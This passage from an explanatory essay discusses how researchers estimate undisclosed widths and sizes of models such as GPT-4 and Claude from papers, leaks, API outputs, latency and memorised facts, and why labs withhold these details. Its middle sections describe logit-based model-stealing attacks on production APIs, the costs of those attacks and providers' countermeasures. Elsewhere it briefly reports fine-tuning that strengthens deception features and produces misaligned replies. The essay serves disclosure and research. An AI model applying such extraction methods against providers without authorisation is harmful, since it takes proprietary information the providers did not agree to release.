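The five-sixths fraction may be rounded, in which case the layer count need not be divisible by six. The 83rd layer of 100, for example, is 83% of the way through, and a researcher could reasonably call that five sixths. The team also used the same fraction for a series of models of increasing size, so either all of them have a layer count divisible by six or the fraction is approximate for some. The team's numbering of GPT-2 small's layers seems to start at zero in the main text but starts at one in an appendix, which labels the last two layers "11/12" and "12/12". This doesn't affect divisibility, because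 five sixths of 96 layers is the 80th layer whether its label is 79 or 80.

Relative depth gives no information about width. Even if GPT-4 were dense and had 96 layers, the formula would give 77 billion parameters at a width of 8,192 and 309 billion at 16,384.

The SAE looks more promising because its size depends on GPT-4's width, $d$. If "16 million" features means $2^{24}$, its encoder and decoder together have about $2 \times 2^{24} \times d$ weights. At an assumed width of 12,288, that is about 412 billion weights, more than twice as many as GPT-3 has.

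Gao and colleagues split this SAE into 512 shards, or parts held on separate processors. The shard count doesn't reveal GPT-4's width, as it could if 512 were the smallest number of shards that fit in memory. Each shard would hold about 0.8 billion weights, and training also stores a gradient, two running averages and a smoothed copy for each weight. At 4 bytes per number, that makes 16 gigabytes per shard, or 32 if GPT-4 were twice as wide. Either would fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

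Much of the memory also went to storing feature values, whose number doesn't depend on GPT-4's width. Each shard computes values for 32,768 features for each token, and the team usually trained on batches of 131,072 tokens. A shard that processed a whole batch at once would have to store 4.3 billion values, about five times the number of its weights. The number of shards could therefore reflect the size of the SAE and the batches more than the width of GPT-4.

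The extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features takes a fixed number of them, set to a power of two close to half the model's width. This number would indicate GPT-4's approximate width, but they did not publish it. If it were 8,192, for example, the width would probably be between about 11,600 and 23,200. The only example they give is 512 for GPT-2 small, whose width is 768. Elsewhere they write that the setting is "typically" 512, but for GPT-4 that would imply a width of around 1,000, less than that of the largest GPT-2.

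### Unconfirmed reports of GPT-4's size

The most specific figures for GPT-4 come from the press, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. In July 2023, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described GPT-4 as a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters. Details soon leaked on Twitter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the report lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts active at a time.

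These figures are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.78 trillion. If each expert has textbook proportions, its 111 billion parameters over 120 layers imply a width of about 10,750, and attention adds another 55 billion. For the same total and number of layers, the dense formula gives a width of about 35,000, which shows how badly it fails on a mixture of experts. The consistency of the figures isn't evidence that the report is right, because anyone who knew the formulas could invent consistent numbers. The figure of 120 layers also passes the test of divisibility by six, but this is weak evidence because one in six whole numbers would pass.

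SemiAnalysis uses cost to argue that GPT-4 is sparse. It calculates that eight Nvidia H100 chips could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, yet OpenAI was offering GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips for $0.06 per thousand tokens. The argument depends on GPT-4 having a trillion parameters. By the firm's estimate, eight H100s can handle about 300 billion MLP parameters, so a much smaller dense model might also match that speed and price.

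Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later showed a slide that mentioned a "1.8T GPT-MoE". According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*, many viewers took this to be GPT-4, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure. Huang may have known the real number because Nvidia supplies the chips that run such models, but the slide could also have repeated the leak, so it isn't clearly a second source.

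### Why a model's outputs reveal its width

At the end of a transformer, one matrix turns the final vector $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h.$$

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so $z$ has about 100,000 entries, while $h$ has only $d$. Every possible list of scores is a combination of the $d$ columns of $W$, so the lists all lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions.

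A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. Suppose it computes the four scores from $h = (h_1, h_2)$ as $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. One prompt produces $h = (3, 1)$ and the scores (3, 1, 4, 2). A second produces $h = (1, 2)$ and the scores (1, 2, 3, −1). A third produces $h = (4, 3)$ and the scores (4, 3, 7, 1), which are the sum of the first two sets. Every other output is also a weighted sum of those two sets. An observer who sees only the scores can count two independent directions and conclude that the width is 2.

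On a real model, the count equals the width if the prompts are varied enough for $h$ to span all its dimensions and if no column of $W$ is redundant. APIs usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores, but for any one output the two differ by the same amount for every token, so researchers can correct for the difference. Rounding errors give every output a small component outside the $d$-dimensional space. Researchers therefore measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction and look for the point where the variation drops sharply.

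Two teams published this idea at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested it on six open models and were off by at most one dimension on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 small, they measured 757 dimensions instead of 768, and found that its outputs use only 757.

### Widths of OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024:

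| Model | Width | Approximate cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, which was still in wide use, but allowed the other three because it had retired those models. The team also recovered the whole output matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to a change of coordinates that nobody can determine from the outputs. They estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not try. They deleted the data afterwards.

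This is much stronger evidence than anything a reader can calculate from the interpretability papers, because the method's results could be checked against known answers and were correct in all five cases. The results also show that product names reveal little about a model's size, since babbage-002 is narrower than babbage.

The second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), published a less certain figure for GPT-3.5 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The variation in these outputs dropped somewhere between dimensions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096 because developers often choose powers of two. Since errors can only add dimensions, they reasoned that about 500 corrupted outputs could account for the excess.

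The measurement gives only an upper limit of about 4,650, so 4,096 is a guess. The preference for powers of two is weak evidence for it, because the widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-3 (12,288) are not powers of two. A width of 4,608, or 36 × 128, would fit the measurement without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. OpenAI knows the width, but under their agreement the other team did not publish the confirmed number.

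Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models of width 4,096 have about 7 billion. The formula gives a similar figure if the model has 32 layers, since 12 × 32 × 4,096² is 6.4 billion. But the number of layers is assumed from other companies' models, and the researchers acknowledge that the total parameter count could be much higher in a mixture of experts. Their method can more reliably detect changes to a model, because the exact space that its outputs occupy works like a signature. Customers could therefore tell when a provider had replaced a model without announcing it.

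According to Carlini and colleagues, GPT-4's size could also be measured this way through its API, but they didn't have permission to test it. The method didn't work on Claude's API because Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores of individual tokens.

### How the companies closed the gap

A web page by the same team, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both restricted users from adjusting token scores and asking for log-probabilities in the same request, which made measuring a model more expensive but not impossible.

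The restrictions seem to have tightened later. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's API as offering score adjustments and the log-probability of the most likely token. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers had removed score adjustments and were returning a log-probability only for the token the model produced.

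A provider could also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues show that adding random numbers to the final vector, along with matching columns in the output matrix, makes GPT-2 small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 without materially changing its predictions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a narrow nonlinear part of the model produces outputs that span more dimensions than the information in them requires. The paper therefore treats how many dimensions the outputs span and how many independent ways they can vary as separate measurements. The character count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the same difference, since it is a single number but traces a curve through six dimensions.

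### Estimating size from response times

Ellis and colleagues also tried to recover depth. Attention compares every token in the input with the tokens before it, so for a long input of $\ell$ tokens, the time before the first word of the answer is approximately

$$T \approx \beta\,L\,\ell^2 d + \alpha.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software, and the team estimated them from models of known size. Given the width, one can calculate the number of layers from how the delay grows with input length, and the model's size from a version of the parameter formula.

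The delay fixes only the product of width and depth, so if the estimated width is 23% too high, the estimated depth will be 19% too low. These errors partly cancel in the parameter count, which depends on $Ld^2$ and will be about 23% too high. If the depth had been known independently, the same error in width would have made the count 51% too high.

On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by an average of 23%. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. Estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, even though the researchers controlled the hardware. One family of Qwen models needed a different value of $\beta$ from the rest, and an outsider wouldn't know which value to use for an undisclosed model.

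The method is also expensive. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, or $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Wider models need more tokens, and the widest models tested had a width of 4,096, a third of GPT-3's. Ellis and colleagues report no result for a production model.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Other researchers have ignored architecture and estimated the parameter count from how much a model knows. A fact such as the founding year of a museum can't be deduced from general principles, so the model has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

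*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token. This makes the test useful for models whose design is secret, but its estimates are imprecise, with a 90% range from about a third to about three times the estimated size.

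*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) infers a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. The method assumes a dense model, so it tends to underestimate mixtures of experts, and Nikolić therefore presents the results as lower bounds. The bounds held for all 16 open mixtures of experts in the test, but they ranged from 11 to 86% of the true size, so no simple correction turns a bound into an estimate.

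The table compares the two methods on models that both researchers tested, with sizes in billions of parameters. Li gives scores but no size estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their entries in the last column are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Lower bound, Nikolić | Point estimate, Nikolić | Estimate and 90% range, Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 | 51 | 79 (25–250) |
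| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 | 390 (120–1,300) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 (677–6,900) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,300 (400–4,100) |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the smallest of the four by both methods' estimates, which fits Anthropic's description of it as lightweight. The point estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18. Both could be partly right if GPT-4.1 is a mixture of experts, since Nikolić's point estimate for one open model of that kind was only a fifth of its true size. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-4.1 is one.

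Training can also distort the scores. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer models' greater tendency to decline questions they are unsure of, rather than to a smaller size. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose "can't answer" features are active by default, may have lost points in the same way.

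GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions, almost the same as GPT-5.1, whose size is estimated at 634 billion parameters, with a range of 198 billion to 2.0 trillion. The unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is near the top of that range, but the range is so wide that a model with 200 billion parameters would also fit.

Some details of a model's design are much easier to recover than its size. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) uses only 20 log-probabilities from a single request to identify the number format in which a model computes its output scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit one. The format reveals nothing about width or depth, but it is a difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the interpretability papers on the two models don't mention.

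## What the laboratories withheld and why

The interpretability papers on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku omit the models' sizes, so outsiders have to estimate them from the models' outputs. The table compares the four main studies, including anything the companies released alongside them. "Partial" means readers get some of the detail or a substitute for it.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs (2024) | GPT-4, SAEs (2024) | GPT-4o, persona features (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, circuit tracing (2025) |
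|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Layer count | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Width | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tokenizer | Partial: simplified version | Given, in a separate release | Given, in a separate release | Partial: three special tokens |
| The model's training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
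| Plot units | Partial: missing on some plots | Partial: compute relative to GPT-4's | Given for behavior scores | Partial: depth without layer numbers |
| SAE or transcoder weights | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Code | Withheld | Given | Partial: test materials | Partial: graph interface and pseudocode |
| Feature viewer | Given | Given | Partial: printed examples | Given |

A company that wants to keep a model's width secret can't publish a sparse autoencoder trained on that model, because anyone could find the width by counting the entries in a single feature's direction vector.

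Gao and colleagues released their training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a viewer that covers both GPT-2 small and the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. The GPT-2 directions have 768 entries each, which reveals nothing undisclosed because that model's design is public. In the viewer, a reader can look up a GPT-4 feature and see passages that activate it, but can't test it on a new passage or steer GPT-4 with it. The reader can therefore judge whether a label fits the displayed passages, but not whether the feature misses other examples of the concept or whether GPT-4 uses it.

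Anthropic's viewer for Claude 3 Sonnet has the same limits. For the circuit-tracing work, Ameisen and colleagues shared guidance on training transcoders, pseudocode for pruning graphs, and a simplified version of their internal graph interface under a license that lets anyone reuse it. Readers can follow every connection in the published graphs of Haiku but can't produce graphs for their own prompts.

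OpenAI is more open about its tokenizers. It distributes the ones for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a free software library, which customers can use to count the tokens they pay for.

### Substitutes for the secret parts

Templeton and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They say that, for this reason, their paper doesn't report the model's size, leaves the units off certain plots, and uses a simplified tokenizer.

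The tokenizer matters because the feature viewer highlights text token by token. If the viewer used Claude's real tokens, someone who collected enough passages could reconstruct much of the vocabulary. The simplified version prevents this, but it also means readers can't tell exactly which of Claude's tokens activated a feature. Anthropic disclosed a little more in 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues listed a token for new lines in addition to the two capitalization tokens.

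Units matter because the cost of training an SAE depends on the width of the model it reads. An SAE with $n$ features has about $2nd$ weights, so at six operations per weight per token, training it on $T$ tokens takes

$$C \approx 12\,n\,d\,T.$$

Suppose a plot showed that an SAE with 1,048,576 features took 10²¹ operations to train on 10 billion tokens. Dividing 10²¹ by 12 × 1,048,576 × 10¹⁰ gives a model width of about 7,950. Omitting the units for compute would hide the width but still show the shape of the curve, which other researchers can use. Templeton and colleagues report, for example, that the loss fell approximately as a power law as compute increased, and that the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

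Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train transcoders for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, but not for Haiku. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which has 42 layers ($L$) and a width of 3,584 ($d$), they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ operations with 5 million features ($n$) and 3 billion training tokens ($T$). The formula $6\,T\,n\,d\,(1 + L/2)$ gives 7.1 × 10²¹. With a similar figure for Haiku, readers could have used the formula to estimate its width for any assumed number of layers.

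Anthropic also illustrated its features with public texts rather than its internal training data. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from the Pile, a large collection of text for language-model research, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They left out Books3, the part of the Pile that consists of pirated books. They chose the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Lindsey and colleagues also used open datasets to illustrate Haiku's features. Wang and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of real conversations with chatbots, to illustrate how GPT-4o's toxic persona feature behaves in chat.

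Substituting public texts does little to weaken claims about what activates a feature, since the researchers ran those texts through the real model. It's a bigger problem for tracing where a feature came from, because Claude may not have read those passages in training. It can also make some features look vaguer than they are. Templeton and colleagues warn that their examples include none of the human-assistant dialogues used in fine-tuning, so they may not clearly show what a feature for such dialogues represents. Leaving out Books3 could similarly remove the best examples of a feature that represents some element of fiction.

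An advantage of public texts over private data is that outsiders can run the same passages through an open model and look for a feature that responds to them.

### The reasons for secrecy

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding details of the model's architecture and training. It says OpenAI planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report doesn't explain how disclosing any particular detail, such as the number of layers, would be dangerous.

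Templeton and colleagues refer readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for a fuller argument. Anthropic starts from the premise that AI improves predictably with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The company expected progress to be fast and feared that competition would lead companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It therefore generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, which by its definition includes research that makes language models more efficient. It was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

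A model's architecture fits this category. If abilities follow predictably from size, data and compute, a company that publishes those numbers next to its test results shows competitors what to build and how well it will perform. Publishing the ratio of depth to width, or the number of experts, may also let competitors skip the expensive experiments used to choose it.

Anthropic classifies interpretability separately, as alignment science, and wants others to benefit from it. Without knowing how many layers Haiku has, readers can still learn that it can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. A laboratory can therefore give safety researchers much of what they need, without helping competitors much, by publishing its method and findings but not the architecture.

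Anthropic also argues that safety research has to include the most capable models, because some problems may appear only in them and some safety methods don't work on smaller ones. On this view, if laboratories had to disclose the design of every model they studied, they might publish only on small research models, leaving no papers about Claude rather than incomplete ones.

The case for withholding weights is stronger still. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, and that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to a model released this way. He is also concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American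 ones.

Some of these arguments don't apply to the details missing from the papers. Knowing how many layers Claude 3 Sonnet has wouldn't let anyone run it without safeguards, because that requires the weights. Distillation requires a model's outputs rather than its architecture, so keeping depth and width secret doesn't prevent it. And the architecture of a model from March 2024 is much less useful to a competitor now than it was then.

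The two reasons are also hard to separate, because both companies give them together without specifying which details each one covers. When researchers measured the widths of OpenAI's models through the API, the company let them publish the figures for ada, babbage and babbage-002 but not for the two GPT-3.5 models, which were in wide use. None of those widths seems dangerous in itself, so the distinction looks mainly commercial.

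Critics also suspect commercial motives in the wider debate over open models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and developers of closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Researchers, startups and advocates of open models replied that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress.

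Five days later, OpenAI was among the dozens of companies that had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Amodei denied wanting to protect Anthropic's business and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. But he rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

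The safety argument may still be right, but a company's commercial motive for secrecy makes its own judgment about what is too dangerous to publish weak evidence, particularly for details as modest as a layer count.

### What outsiders can't check

To replicate the finding about Claude 3 Sonnet's addition feature, a researcher would have to record the model's activations, train an SAE on them, and then change the activations while the model runs. Customers can't do any of this, so they can't verify Anthropic's results. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to *Core views* that API access isn't enough for interpretability research and gives this as a reason to build its own models.

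Interpretability depends on outside checks more than many fields do, because researchers have so much freedom in choosing and labeling features. When OpenAI announced its GPT-4 features, it admitted it had no good way to check its interpretations. An independent team with access could label the features without seeing the original labels, choose its own prompts, and report how often the claimed effects failed to appear.

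The claims about behavior are easier to check. Anyone with access to Haiku could have it add 36 and 59, then ask how it found the answer and compare its explanation with the one in the paper. They could also suggest a wrong answer to a hard problem and see whether the model's reasoning changed to match. But these tests can't show whether Haiku uses one path to find the last digit of the sum and another to estimate its size.

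In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Users could confirm that the steering worked, but they couldn't choose another feature or try a random direction at the same strength, the comparisons that critics of SAEs ask for. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025, so customers can no longer repeat even the ordinary prompts in the study.

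Other questions require more than access to a finished model. Lindsey and colleagues invite further work on how planning emerges with model size and training, and on how the assistant's goals develop during fine-tuning. To study this in Haiku, researchers would need copies saved at different points in its training and smaller models trained the same way. Outsiders can study such questions only in models whose developers have published those copies.

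### Repeating the methods on open models

The laboratories' best reply is that others can test the methods even if they can't test the models. Two months after the circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship program developed it, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia. Users can enter their own prompts, change feature values and see the effect on the output. The developers had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and shared features across languages in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

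The tools have since come closer to the method used on Haiku. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a version of the library that supports cross-layer transcoders, along with trained ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. By 2026, the library also supported TopK transcoders trained at Meta, and Neuronpedia listed a community project to replicate interpretability papers.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied circuit tracing to a mechanism that researchers already understood. They could therefore check the method's result against a known answer, which isn't possible with a new finding about Haiku.

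Cost isn't a serious obstacle for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $630 and $11,500. They add that researchers can still learn something useful from cheaper alternatives, including the model's own neurons.

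Google DeepMind has made much of this training unnecessary. Its 2024 Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Producing them took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's Gemma graphs also used transcoders from this project. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

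Much of the evidence against SAEs, including the tests with frozen directions and random networks, also comes from open models. Researchers could study these models without anyone's permission, and they found problems that the studies of Claude and GPT-4 had not. This is good reason to think that access to the closed models would reveal more.

Replication on open models has been most successful for the persona features. Like OpenAI, Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters and deception in open models, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with individual features could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behavior. This agreement makes it much more likely that OpenAI found a general pattern rather than an accident of one model or SAE. It doesn't confirm the specific figures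 for GPT-4o, such as the 57% rate of misaligned replies under steering.

The difference in scale is a greater problem for circuit tracing. Looking for planned rhymes in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wouldn't show whether Haiku plans rhymes, or how. Anthropic argues that it needs to study large models because they are qualitatively different from small ones. If so, experiments on small open models can't settle what happens inside Claude.

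In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights and architecture of two larger models:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Width | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |

A reader can check these figures against each other. Each expert has three matrices of 2,880 × 2,880, or 24.9 million parameters. In the larger model, 128 experts in each of 36 layers hold 114.7 billion parameters, which is 98% of the total. The formula for a dense model, $12Ld^2$, gives 3.6 billion, about 1/33 of the total, because it leaves out the extra experts.

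With gpt-oss, researchers can study a capable OpenAI model directly, but they can't assume that GPT-4 has the same design. They also can't trace a feature to the documents that produced it, because OpenAI didn't publish the training data. Anthropic has no comparable open model.

The release also weakens the safety argument for keeping GPT-4's architecture undisclosed. The larger gpt-oss model is much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and science questions, yet OpenAI considered it safe to publish its complete design and weights. Competition remains a plausible reason for the secrecy, especially if later OpenAI products still use parts of GPT-4's design.

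### What regulators can see

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document some of what the papers withhold. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, the type and origin of the training data, and the training compute. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content but not to the model's size.

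Businesses that build products on a model have a right to some of the same information, in less detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which includes a standard form for the documentation. On the form, a developer gives the authorities the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures, but gives businesses only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Even that range is narrower than the estimates based on obscure facts, whose upper limit is about nine times the lower one.

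On the form, companies are also asked to describe the architecture in general terms. They could do so without stating the number of layers or the width, so even the regulators might not receive the numbers that readers of the interpretability papers look for.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The later deadline covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a company that withdraws a model before the deadline may never have to document it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the emotion study, came out in September 2025, so the duties applied to it from its release. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, but not the documentation duty.

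The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documentation isn't enough to judge whether a company complies or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. An expert who could read and change the model's activations could repeat a steering experiment to confirm a claim about a feature, which isn't possible with a parameter count. But the Commission has this power only to enforce the Act, so it couldn't demand access just to replicate a scientific paper.
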